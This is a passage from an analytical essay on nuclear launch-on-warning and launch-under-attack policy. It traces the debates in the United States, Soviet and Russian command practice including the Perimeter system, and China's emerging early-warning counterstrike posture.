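Odom's next objection was fratricide. If the president launched the Minutemen under attack and ordered one of the large attack plans a few minutes later, explosions from the first wave would destroy many warheads in the second. The war plan depended on exact timing to prevent this, and an early launch would disrupt that timing. He also feared that the option would leak, because the public would take it as an admission that the United States had fallen behind.

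Fratricide was the easiest of these problems to fix, since planners could schedule everything to launch together, and they later adopted something close to this. The Strategic Air Command persuaded Brown that the war plan's aims required bombers and submarine missiles as well as Minutemen, and during the 1980s launch under attack grew into one of the major attack options. There is no sign that Odom's memorandum influenced this change, which worsened the escalation problem he worried about.

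### The Defense Department's answer

The Archive's editors doubt that the memorandum went further than Brzezinski, so Brown probably never read it. The department's reply therefore has to be inferred from Brown's other statements.

Brown thought a silo could still be worth targeting after its missile had been launched. At a White House meeting in April 1979, he argued that the Soviet Union might reload its silos in as little as 12 hours, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979). Howard Stoertz, the senior intelligence officer for strategic forces, thought it would take a couple of days. Either estimate gives some reason to hit an empty silo, but neither requires hitting it within half an hour.

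After two false alerts in 1980, Brown wrote to Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might mislead again. But *Time* quoted him as saying there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) also records that he was confident "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

This is a fair answer to the fear of launching by mistake, provided people have enough time to recognise that the data are ambiguous. But the same safeguards would also keep the missiles in their silos during a real attack that began by blinding the sensors, because the data would be ambiguous then too. Brown could accept this because he valued the option to launch under attack mainly for its effect on Soviet planners before a war.

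Carter's Presidential Directive 59 of 1980 settled the matter by keeping the option. It stated that launch on warning was not American policy, but called for "pre-planned options" for it if an attack threatened vulnerable missiles. The National Security Archive describes the directive as a bureaucratic compromise. Odom saw little value in the war plan's massive attacks, but he could not ignore the Strategic Air Command, which considered them essential.

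### Reagan's directive and its successors

Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's directive in October 1981 with National Security Decision Directive 13, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. Under the new directive, the United States would not rely on an irrevocable launch but would keep Moscow uncertain about whether it would launch under attack. The wording allows a president to launch under attack and prohibits only a force that could not retaliate any other way.

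The rest of the directive shows that Reagan's officials meant to rely on the ability to retaliate after a massive strike that came without strategic warning, and on a Secure Reserve Force, chosen largely for its chances of survival, that commanders could hold back for a long period and still use. A force that could do all this would not need to fire early. But the officials also made Soviet nuclear forces and their command system the top-priority targets, which gave planners a continuing reason to want to strike quickly.

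The option was also less usable than Moscow may have supposed. A few months before Reagan signed the directive, the Pentagon's report on the command system had called the chance of reliably carrying out a launch under attack "extremely low". Uncertainty can still deter an attack, but only if the other side does not know about the weakness or cannot be sure of exploiting it.

The Archive's editors think the directive appeared to forbid launching ICBMs on warning but permit launch under attack, a thin distinction because the Joint Chiefs defined the two terms identically. In 1997 Robert Bell, a White House official, gave a stricter account of Bill Clinton's new guidance. According to Arms Control Today, he said American forces had to be able to absorb a nuclear strike, and that policy was to confirm an attack by "actual detonations" before retaliating. He acknowledged that the United States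 had always been technically able to fire sooner.

George W. Bush warned as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks". Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack in nuclear planning. Neither changed the quick-reaction posture of the Minuteman missiles. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon. In 2024 the Defense Department said that the country keeps the capability but does not depend on it. This statement is close to Reagan's formula and does not mention waiting for detonations. It was still the official position in 2026.

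### Urgent targets or vulnerable silos?

The order of events supports the urgent-target explanation. The Air Force had missiles that could launch in thirty seconds, and a list of 600 targets to hit quickly, about a decade before the silos would be in danger even by the Pentagon's worst-case estimate. The later growth of the option also supports this explanation. A president who only wanted to save the Minutemen would not need to fire missiles from submarines that were safe at sea. The Strategic Air Command wanted those missiles included because it was trying to carry out the war plan.

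But the planners' case for speed was weaker than it looked. Sloss's team concluded that it could not determine from targeting alone whether the United States needed to destroy hardened targets quickly. If Soviet forces were already on alert, they would probably fire before American warheads arrived, so it might not matter whether those warheads took minutes or hours. Brown himself said in January 1979 that even slow cruise missiles would stop Soviet silos from becoming a sanctuary, the New Zealand newspaper Press (1979) reported.

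By April Brown was less satisfied with slow weapons. When David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, asked whether cruise missiles could do the job, Brown raised the danger of reloading. When Aaron suggested submarine missiles, Brown said they could eventually become accurate enough, but communications might not allow a quick enough launch. That left the silo-based Minuteman missiles, which were best suited to destroying hardened targets quickly but were also the ones an attacker could find. Brown told the meeting that the country needed "less vulnerable quick response hard target capabilities", a phrase that combines the two explanations.

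The fear for the silos was therefore real, but mostly because losing them would mean losing a particular way of fighting. Officials who asked only whether the United States could still retaliate tended to reject dependence on early launch. McNamara preferred stronger silos or more missiles. The RAND analysts of 1975 thought worries about a disarming attack were exaggerated, and did not consider the silo force's survival important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment". Even in 1981, when the silos' weakness dominated the debate, one of the nine proposals the Congressional Research Service gave Congress was simply to recognise that the missiles were invulnerable.

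This fear could encourage a first strike as well as launch on warning. At the same meeting in April 1979, Brown said that the vulnerability of American missiles could increase the incentive to "go first" in a crisis. Walter Slocombe, another Pentagon official, added that aiming the most accurate American warheads at the Soviet SS-18s would be quite effective and would create a strong incentive to pre-empt. Both men were describing American incentives, even though the United States had submarines at sea and could have retaliated without its Minuteman missiles.

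## Soviet and Russian practice

Soviet officials suspected that the United States had the incentive Brown and Slocombe had described. As the Cold War ended, John Hines, a former American defence analyst, interviewed retired Soviet generals, missile designers and Communist Party officials. Hines (1995) reported in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* that almost all of them had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Their accounts contradict each other on details, such as how many minutes a missile needed to launch, but largely agree with the Soviet General Staff Academy's lectures from 1973 to 1975.

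### Three options and an ambiguous name

Soviet planners prepared to strike pre-emptively, to retaliate after riding out an attack, and to carry out a retaliatory-meeting strike (*otvetno-vstrechny udar*), launching Soviet missiles while American missiles were still in flight.

The term "retaliatory-meeting strike" is ambiguous because a large attack does not land all at once, and American missiles could still be in flight after the first warheads had exploded. Hines took the term to mean launch on warning, with the two sides' missiles passing in mid-air. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet government's Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, wrote that the order for such a strike could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on the territory of the country under attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, published Khromov's notes on the website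 of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019). Podvig thinks the Russian term for launch on warning is *vstrechny udar*, or "meeting strike", and Khromov told him that the Soviet Union had never relied on that kind of strike.

If Khromov's account is the accurate one, a false alarm alone could not have led to a Soviet launch. A faulty satellite could have reported missiles that did not exist, but a launch would also have required a nuclear explosion.

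### From hours to a minute

In 1958, the Soviet Union deployed its first unit of R-7 missiles, which could reach the continental United States, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. These missiles were almost useless for retaliation. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, told Hines that crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to attach its warhead. An American attack would have landed long before they finished, so Soviet doctrine in the 1960s called for pre-emption. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, however, Podvig (2025) thinks commanders gave strategy little attention. He thinks they assumed that a crisis would give them time to ready their forces and that many launchers would either survive an attack or fire first.

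At first, missiles in silos were still vulnerable. Between 1964 and 1966, engineers at the Semipalatinsk test site put missiles in full-scale silos and set off buried explosives at distances from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. In some kinds of ground, an explosion a kilometre away could push a silo three metres out of the earth. A single hit would typically disable two silos if they were less than two kilometres apart.

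Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the missile industry's main research institute, wanted much stronger silos, while the Defence Ministry wanted more missiles. At a meeting in 1966, a deputy defence minister reported that keeping the old silo design had paid for 72 extra missiles. Mozzhorin replied that wooden silos would have paid for many more. Some officers said that protection hardly mattered because the missiles would be launched before the attack arrived. Mozzhorin asked whether anyone could really decide in ten minutes to push a button that might kill millions of people, on the word of a duty general watching a radar screen.

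Andrei Grechko, the defence minister from 1967, rejected his argument. He said the country would not repeat the mistakes of 1941, when Germany surprised it, by waiting to be hit over the head. In July 1969 the Defence Council met at Yalta to choose between two new missiles. It bought both and settled the argument about strategy, but accounts differ on how. Hines concludes that the meeting led to a doctrine of launch under attack. Podvig writes that a high-level commission, set up to resolve the same dispute, recommended a "deep second strike", which meant riding out the attack, and that the Soviet Union considered launch on warning and rejected it. Mozzhorin, who was at Yalta, remembered that the meeting decided to build invulnerable missiles instead of a larger number of vulnerable ones. His memory fits Podvig's account better, since a government that expects to launch its missiles before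 they are hit has little reason to spend heavily on strengthening their silos.

By the mid-1970s, Soviet crews could launch a missile about a minute after receiving the order, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for the first missiles in silos. An order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. These improvements made early launch more practical, but they would also have helped a force that had ridden out an attack, because its crews could receive new targets and fire within minutes.

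Political leaders had meanwhile grown more afraid of nuclear war. At an exercise in 1972, officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. He trembled when they asked him to push a button, according to a general's recollection in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had renounced pre-emption by 1980, but Hines thinks the armed forces never completely abandoned it.

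The sensors arrived later than the fast missiles. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that the first two warning radars, which entered service in 1970, were probably meant mainly to support Moscow's missile defences. In 1972 designers proposed a network that could support launch on warning. The network would combine ordinary radars with infrared satellites, later known as Oko, and over-the-horizon radars, which detect distant launches by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere. The over-the-horizon radars never played a significant part. The main ordinary radars began combat duty in two stages, in October 1976 and January 1979.

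Hines dated the Soviet ability to launch on warning to the mid-1970s and credited it partly to over-the-horizon radars. That date seems several years too early. The missiles were fast enough by then, but the warning network was not ready.

### How much did American counterforce explain?

Fear of American counterforce clearly affected what the Soviet Union built. Mozzhorin argued for stronger silos because the American Minuteman had become much more accurate. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the party's Central Committee, said mobile missiles were a response to the accuracy of the American MX. According to Soviet estimates, greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

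Satellite photographs showed Soviet officers that American missile silos were close together and had relatively little overhead protection. The General Staff concluded from this that the United States could not intend the missiles to ride out an attack, and for two decades it routinely described them in its papers as first-strike weapons. American officials worried during those years that the same silos were too vulnerable.

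Fear of a first strike does not explain why the Soviet Union chose one remedy over another. Grechko and Mozzhorin both took the threat of an American attack seriously, but Grechko wanted early launch and Mozzhorin wanted stronger silos. The danger was also not acute when the leadership chose a policy of riding out an attack. Podvig points out that American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough for a disarming strike, and that Soviet planners were quite confident that a significant share of Soviet missiles would survive.

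Many of the missiles had little to do with strategy. Kataev described a factory director who asked the defence minister, Dmitrii Ustinov, to take a few dozen missiles the army did not need, because otherwise he could not feed his workers, and Ustinov took them. The size of the Soviet force is therefore poor evidence of how its leaders meant to use it, although American analysts often treated it as evidence of their intentions. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) describes how the Soviet modernisation of the 1970s made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable. But the new multiple-warhead missiles and hardened silos resulted from the Soviet decision to rely on a second strike.

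Counterforce better explains the change that began in the early 1980s, when Soviet engineers started preparing the force to retaliate while an attack was still under way. They hardened the R-36M2, a heavy silo missile, from its electronics to its body, and gave it a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov told Podvig that this programme, especially the electronics, cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s. This spending suggests that the Soviet Union was not sure its missiles would launch before any warheads landed.

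### Short flights and decapitation

In the early 1980s NATO deployed American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe. The officials Hines interviewed said these weapons could destroy command posts deep inside the Soviet Union with very little warning. They had also read Carter's 1980 directive as a plan for a surprise attack on the Soviet leadership. According to the History News Network, Soviet documents confirm that senior figures in the intelligence services, the armed forces and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that the West might use NATO's 1983 exercises as cover for a first strike.

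The command system was already the weakest part of the Soviet force. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the Strategic Rocket Forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The missile industry's institute put the figure at 6%, and the Rocket Forces' institute at 10%. One problem was that a single military cable connected Moscow to the Far East.

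These numbers were a strong argument for firing early, but early launch did not solve the problem of missiles a few minutes away, as the Pentagon had found in 1981, so the Soviet Union needed a way to retaliate after losing Moscow.

### From alarm to launch order

Podvig bases his account of the Soviet command procedure on *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003), by Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces. In peacetime the system could not physically carry out a launch order. If sensors indicated an attack, duty officers assessed the warning and then opened a conference call that probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Those on the call could agree to send a "preliminary command", which connected the links needed to transmit a launch order but did not itself launch any missiles.

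The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. After confirmation, the leaders could decide whether to launch. Khromov told Podvig that the leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile, or even a single explosion, if they thought it was an accident.

This procedure let Soviet leaders respond to an alarm without starting a war. A general secretary could send the preliminary command on weaker evidence than an American president would need to launch missiles, because he could still decide not to fire afterward.

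The procedure had an obvious weakness. The explosions that confirmed the attack might also kill the people waiting for them.

### How Perimeter works

Perimeter is a backup system for sending the launch order if an attack destroys the leadership and the ordinary communications. It uses command missiles, which broadcast orders to other missiles from the air. Kataev told Hines that design work began in the mid-1960s and that the command missiles were operational by the mid-to-late 1970s. Even if he dated their entry into service several years too early, the project began long before the Pershing II reached Europe, so it cannot have started as a response to that missile.

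Perimeter depends on the preliminary command. When the leaders send it, they also give a reserve command post conditional authority to order a launch. The post must then establish, using instruments that record seismic shocks and other effects, that nuclear weapons have exploded on national territory. It must also establish that it has lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Podvig concludes that even if both conditions are met, someone in the chain of command still has to assess the situation and decide whether to fire.

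If that person decides to fire, the command missiles take off. They transmit the launch order and release codes for 20 to 50 minutes while they fly over the missile fields, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig. The silo missiles can then launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too.

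The best-known description of Perimeter, as a "Dead Hand" that fires by itself, is also the most doubtful. Hines heard conflicting accounts. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces, said a system existed that would retaliate automatically once leaders had switched it on, and Kataev agreed. Viktor Surikov said he had helped design the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. Danilevich said the Soviet Union had stopped work on it because it was too dangerous and unreliable.

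Soviet documents support Surikov and Danilevich. Podvig reports that officials in the 1980s discussed turning on an automatic mode in a period of high tension and telling the adversary they had done so, but that the idea had too little support among the leaders and the system never operated that way. According to the 2001 chapter, officials also worried that nobody could stop the automatic sequence once it had begun.

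It is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post have to decide whether to fire. If their instructions are to fire whenever both conditions hold, the human decision may be little more than a formality.

### Did a guarantee of retaliation reduce the pressure?

Podvig, of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, argues that this arrangement took considerable pressure off Soviet leaders because they had no irreversible decision to make until they knew an attack was real. He therefore thinks the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 were less dangerous than people usually believe.

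The earlier rule for launching shows why he could be right. Let V be the value a leader puts on retaliating, and r the probability that retaliation will still happen if the leader waits. The gain from firing now is then G = (1 − r)V, and the leader should fire only if the probability that the attack is real is greater than

C / (C + (1 − r)V).

If C, the harm from launching on a false alarm, equals V, the threshold is about 53% when r is 10% and about 91% when r is 90%. The difference shrinks when C is much larger than V, as in the earlier example.

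The decision depends on what the leader believes r to be, so Perimeter could not reassure people who doubted that it would work. Senior Soviet officers disagreed about r. Kalashnikov still thought in 1993 that improvements to the command system had not done enough to preserve the ability to retaliate after a first strike. Surikov said that, for the same reason, the General Staff had never really accepted a purely retaliatory strike.

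A guarantee of some retaliation is also less useful to a state that wants to retaliate on a large scale. Soviet requirements were modest. Podvig cites a Soviet document which suggests that planners expected only about 15% of their mobile launchers to survive an attack, and counted on the survivors to destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government satisfied with retaliation on that scale could wait until after an attack to launch.

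The arrangement also shifted some of the danger to the period when the preliminary command was in force. Because that command is not a launch order, leaders might send it on fairly weak evidence. A false alarm, an accidental nuclear explosion and a communications failure could then together have satisfied the reserve post's conditions. That combination is much less likely than a false alarm alone, but the events might not be independent during a conventional war.

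The historical evidence is also inconclusive. The Soviet Union was making its retaliation faster in the early 1980s, when, by Kataev's account, Perimeter's command missiles were in service. Perimeter may have helped leaders wait for explosions before retaliating, but it did not make them willing to ride out the whole attack.

### Blair against Podvig

Bruce Blair believed that launch on warning had become central to Soviet planning. The 2001 chapter took much of its account of Soviet command from Blair's *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces* (1995) and called the launch-on-warning strike the main option in Soviet doctrine. Podvig later wrote that the book had borrowed too much terminology from American debates, and Khromov had written corrections in the margins of a copy.

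Several pieces of evidence support Blair's view. In the academy lectures of 1973 to 1975, Soviet officers learned that the warning system should alert the high command within three to four minutes, so that a strike could leave before American warheads landed. Korobushin and others told Hines that the Soviet Union preferred the retaliatory-meeting strike. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) listed launch on warning as one of the three types of strike that came out of the Cold War, and saw "absolutely no reason" to believe that either country had discarded any of them. He urged both presidents to give up launches based on early-warning data and to stop practising them. His account is hard to dismiss because he had directed the Rocket Forces' research institute.

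The lectures are weaker evidence than they look because they came before the radar network was in service and so describe a goal. Korobushin's preference is ambiguous for the reason Khromov gave, since it could mean firing before the first explosion or just after it. Dvorkin's statement is clearer on this point because he wrote specifically about acting on early-warning data.

Podvig's main argument is about geography. The United States has radars in Greenland and Britain that can detect missiles well before they reach North America. The Soviet Union had no radars so far forward, and its own radars detected incoming warheads too late to leave much time for a decision. Satellites could give an earlier alarm, but leaders who wanted radar confirmation would still have had to wait just as long. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically have launched on satellite and radar data alone,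 but he thinks this would have been extremely risky, and unnecessary because the Soviet force was designed to retaliate after losses.

Podvig's reading better explains what the Soviet Union built, including the preliminary command, the reserve command posts and missiles that could fly through nuclear explosions, while Blair's better explains what some senior officers wanted. The Soviet Union could launch on warning by the 1980s and probably planned for it as an option, but the case that it relied on it is weak. This makes a false alarm in calm times less worrying, but in a crisis a general who expected few missiles to receive their orders after an attack might have pressed for a launch before it.

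In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006), Podvig counted an accidental launch resulting from launch on warning and high alert among the most significant nuclear risks that governments could reduce without waiting for disarmament.

### Russian policy since 2018

In October 2018 Vladimir Putin said that in a nuclear war Russia would respond to an attack already on its way, and the aggressors would "simply perish". The Russian Nuclear Forces Project acknowledges that this sounds like launch on warning, but advises taking it with "a pinch of salt".

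Official doctrine has since become more explicit. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against its territory or its allies. In 2024 it extended the condition beyond ballistic missiles by adding reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". Podvig sees these passages as a clear sign that Russia might launch on warning data alone. He adds that they do not show that Russia prefers this option, and that Moscow may have published them to make an attacker less certain, as Reagan's directive was meant to do. He expects Russia's basic procedure to be the one the Soviet Union designed, because the reasons for it have not changed.

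The warning system deteriorated for years. Latvia demolished an unfinished Soviet radar at Skrunda in 1995, and the older radar there stopped working in August 1998, leaving a gap over the North Atlantic that a radar near Moscow covered only partly and with less warning. In 2002 Podvig judged that the system could still detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches. He doubted that Russia could rebuild it.

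He was too pessimistic about that. Russia has since built a new generation of radars, called Voronezh, and in 2015 it began launching Tundra satellites to replace Oko. Russia publishes little about how well these systems work, so their condition in 2026 is hard to judge from outside. New equipment can close gaps in coverage and make a false alarm less likely. It does much less to lengthen the time between radar confirmation and the first explosion, because the radars are still on Russian soil.

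## China's early-warning counterstrike

When Russia began replacing its warning satellites, outsiders had been speculating for about a decade about whether China would build a strategic warning system at all (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). In traditional Chinese thinking, a country that could retaliate after an attack did not need early warning, according to Cheng (2025) in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mao Zedong wanted the bomb to prevent "nuclear blackmail", and he and his successors claimed that a "lean and effective" arsenal would be enough.

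### Separate warheads and low alert

China therefore kept its missiles and warheads apart. Kristensen and colleagues believe that most of the warheads are still in regional stores or a central hardened store in the Qinling mountains. Special units would move them to the missile brigades by road or rail. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls this level of readiness "moderate".

Analysts have described six stages, from day-to-day readiness to launch. In the second, the missile bases speed up preparations and tighten security, and in the third they move to maximum readiness. Designated base commanders then receive authority to launch, but only on formal orders from the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping controls the armed forces. A preparatory order next gives the launch units their exact timing, and a formal order authorises them to fire.

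The Chinese government gave a shorter version in an April 2026 report to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the report, China's forces normally stand at moderate alert, the commission raises the alert when the country faces a nuclear threat, and a counterstrike follows if the country "suffers a nuclear attack".

This practice suits missiles that an enemy cannot find, unlike missiles in silos. Kristensen and colleagues argue that no enemy could stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, because the launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas. They also expect any nuclear attack to follow a period of tension or conventional war, which would give China time to fit the warheads.

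Some units have practised a faster response. During an exercise in November 2021, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. The Chinese account does not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

### What the counterstrike needs

*Yujing fanji*, or early-warning counterstrike, is the Chinese term for a posture that the Pentagon treats as launch on warning. Both require sensors, missiles ready to launch and a fast command system.

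China's warning satellites belong to a series called Tongxin Jishu Shiyan. Beijing describes them as telecommunications satellites but has published little about them. Cheng counted three with a warning role, while the Pentagon thought China probably had five by early 2025. On the ground, China has large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning an antenna. They are at sites from Xinjiang in the far west to Zhejiang and Shandong on the east coast.

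Missiles are the most visible part of China's early-warning counterstrike. Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos in three fields in its northern deserts, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. The silos are for solid-fuel missiles, which don't need to be fuelled before launch. They are about three kilometres apart. Based on the Soviet test results, that distance should keep one hit from disabling two silos.

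Outsiders know least about the command system. The Strategic Support Force ran the radars until Beijing dissolved it in 2024. Cheng thinks this change probably brought early warning under closer supervision by the Central Military Commission. She doubts that Xi would pre-delegate authority to fire, because he has concentrated power in himself and his repeated purges of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, suggest that he does not trust it. If only Xi can give the order, the warning has to reach him within a few minutes, wherever he is.

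### What the Pentagon reported in December 2025

*The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) highlights technical details that the Pentagon first disclosed in its annual report on the Chinese armed forces, published on 23 December 2025. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Radars can probably detect incoming missiles thousands of kilometres away. The PLA had likely loaded more than 100 of the new silos with DF-31-class missiles. In December 2024, it also launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre into western China.

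An alert four minutes into an ICBM's flight would leave about 26 minutes to assess the warning, decide and launch. If a submarine fired from close enough to cut the flight to 12 minutes, the same alert would leave only eight. In an earlier work that Cheng quotes, Hans Kristensen expected a Chinese system to allow only "a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact."

Kristensen and colleagues were still using the 2025 edition in July 2026. Gebara's testimony to Congress that April about a Chinese "policy shift" was consistent with it.

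### Observations and inferences

Other countries can observe silos, radars and missile tests from space, but the Pentagon has to infer their purpose. In its report, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon judges that the PLA has "likely loaded" the silos, which are "very likely intended to support" an early-warning counterstrike. The judgement about purpose depends on the judgement about loading.

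In September 2024 China fired an ICBM about 11,000 kilometres from Hainan into the Pacific, its first test over the open ocean since 1980. The Pentagon interpreted the test as training for launches that would send a nuclear signal in a crisis. Decker Eveleth, of the research organisation CNA, suggested that it might have simulated an early-warning counterstrike and shown Chinese leaders that the force was reliable. The launches of December 2024 are better evidence of preparation for such a counterstrike, because a force that plans to fire before incoming missiles land must launch many missiles quickly. But a force would also need to do this if it planned to strike first, or if it had survived one wave of attack and expected another.

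The Pentagon is also assessing a country it prepares to fight, and it rarely publishes the intelligence behind its assessments. Kristensen and colleagues warn that such assessments can reflect worst-case thinking. American forecasts of the Chinese arsenal have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s.

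The latest report to Congress offers some evidence that officials were not only trying to cause alarm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the report departed from the language of recent editions and found that Chinese warhead production had slowed. However, officials kept their forecast that China would have 1,000 warheads by 2030.

The claim about loaded silos is hard to check. Kristensen and colleagues examined images from several commercial satellite companies and saw no widespread loading at any of the three fields, though they accept that they could have missed it. In spring 2024, camouflage covers hid more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for loading a missile, and the crews beneath them were probably making repairs. American intelligence had reported that corruption had left China with silo lids that did not work well enough for an effective launch.

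Their estimate of about 620 warheads does not settle the matter, because it is not independent of the Pentagon's. They can get above 600 from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, so their total includes many warheads for missiles that China is still deploying. Citing it to confirm the Pentagon's figure would partly count the same evidence twice.

### Has the posture changed?

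Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, concluded that China had everything it needed for a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning posture but did not appear to have adopted one. Their study, funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, was more cautious than the view the Pentagon itself published that December. Cheng, also writing in December, judged that China was probably adopting the posture. She could not tell how many silos it would cover, how sure Chinese leaders would want to be before firing, or how far they would delegate the decision.

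These conclusions are compatible, since Logan and Saunders describe what China had done by mid-2025 and Cheng describes where it was heading. But Cheng's evidence is thinnest on the most important question, whether China's posture has changed. She looked for warning satellites, warning radars, silos on higher alert and Chinese research in favour of early warning, and found all of them. The satellites and radars show that China is acquiring the ability to launch on warning, and the research shows that some of its officers are interested. Only the silos' alert status would show a change in posture, and for that she relies on the Defense Intelligence Agency, which wrote in 2024 that China was integrating its newer silos into an early-warning counterstrike posture.

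China also stores warheads apart from its missiles, which suggests that it has not completed the change to early-warning counterstrike. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi's purges make it unlikely that he would hand warheads over to the military in normal times. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China had about 24 warheads on missiles, far too few to arm 100 silos.

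All of this would be consistent if China meant to launch on warning only in a crisis. On an ordinary day, most of its missiles would have no warheads, and the force would have to ride out a surprise attack. Once the Central Military Commission raised the alert, crews would fit the warheads, and Xi could then choose to fire before impact. No public evidence proves this is the plan. But Kristensen and colleagues report that crews would probably fit the warheads at the silo fields, and that workers have been digging tunnels beside the Yumen silos since early 2025, possibly to store warheads. The Pentagon also wrote in 2024 that only some Chinese units were at heightened readiness.

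Under such an arrangement, a false alarm outside a crisis would be much less dangerous than one in the United States, where silo-based missiles are always ready to launch. During a crisis, it could be just as dangerous, or more so if Chinese crews had never kept armed missiles on alert for long.

### Why China would want to fire early

Many accounts of the Chinese build-up explain only why China wants more warheads. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size and shape of the force have followed leaders' judgements about the main adversary. On this account, China is applying an old strategy to a new adversary. John Culver, a former American intelligence analyst, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that China believes it gave in to nuclear blackmail at least three times and has decided not to do so again. Either motive could have led China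 to build a larger force of hidden mobile missiles that could safely wait until after an attack to retaliate.

Missile defence bears more directly on early launch. In the earlier worked example, the attacker aims two warheads at each silo and finds half the mobile missiles. Under the same assumptions, a state with 100 missiles in silos and 100 on road vehicles would have 54 left if it rode out the attack, but could fire about 140 if it launched early.

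| Warheads that the defences stop | Warheads that arrive after ride-out | Warheads that arrive after early launch | Advantage of early launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | about 140 | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 34 | about 120 | 3.5 times |
| 40 | 14 | about 100 | 7 times |

These numbers are invented, apart from the rough count of loaded silos, but they show why a state that fears missile defences would find early launch more attractive. The state could instead add 100 mobile missiles. If the attacker found half of them, the state could still ride out the attack and deliver 64 warheads past a defence that stops 40, and the advantage of early launch would fall below 2.5 times.

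This alternative depends on the vehicles staying hidden. Some Chinese military researchers doubt that the arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026).

According to the Arms Control Association, China accused the United States in a November 2025 white paper of "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense on purpose". China also announced in the paper that it was improving its early warning, command system, rapid response and ability to penetrate defences, but it did not confirm that it was pursuing an early-warning counterstrike.

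Golden Dome, the national missile shield that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, makes this complaint more understandable. Earlier American defences were not designed to stop a Chinese attack, whereas Trump's order covers attacks by major powers. But Golden Dome cannot have started the change, and at most gives Beijing a reason to complete it. Chinese military writers described the early-warning counterstrike in 2013, and work on the silo fields began in 2020.

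Chinese strategists worry that the United States might destroy Chinese nuclear missiles with conventional precision weapons. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), by Henrik Stålhane Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan, examines this problem. In a security dilemma, each side takes precautions that the other sees as threats. Cheng draws on their work to argue that mixing nuclear and conventional forces makes this dilemma harder to escape, especially in a possible war over Taiwan. An American strike on conventional missiles could hit nuclear ones, and Chinese planners might not believe it was a mistake.

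Launch on warning is a poor answer to conventional strikes by cruise missiles and bombers. These give off much less heat than a ballistic missile, so infrared satellites have trouble detecting them, and a nuclear reply to a conventional attack would break China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Distance offers China better protection. Kristensen and colleagues note that the new silo fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

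Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more weight on China's domestic politics. By Cheng's account, he argues that the circle around Xi has become more closed and more dependent on loyalty, which has reduced discussion of nuclear policy and allowed the arsenal to grow quickly. He describes a leadership that is both insecure and ambitious, reacting to American programmes while hedging against an uncertain future. This argument explains the speed of the build-up persuasively, and it would also explain why Beijing has never given a clear reason for it. It does less to explain the interest in early warning, which military writers were already advocating soon after Xi took office.

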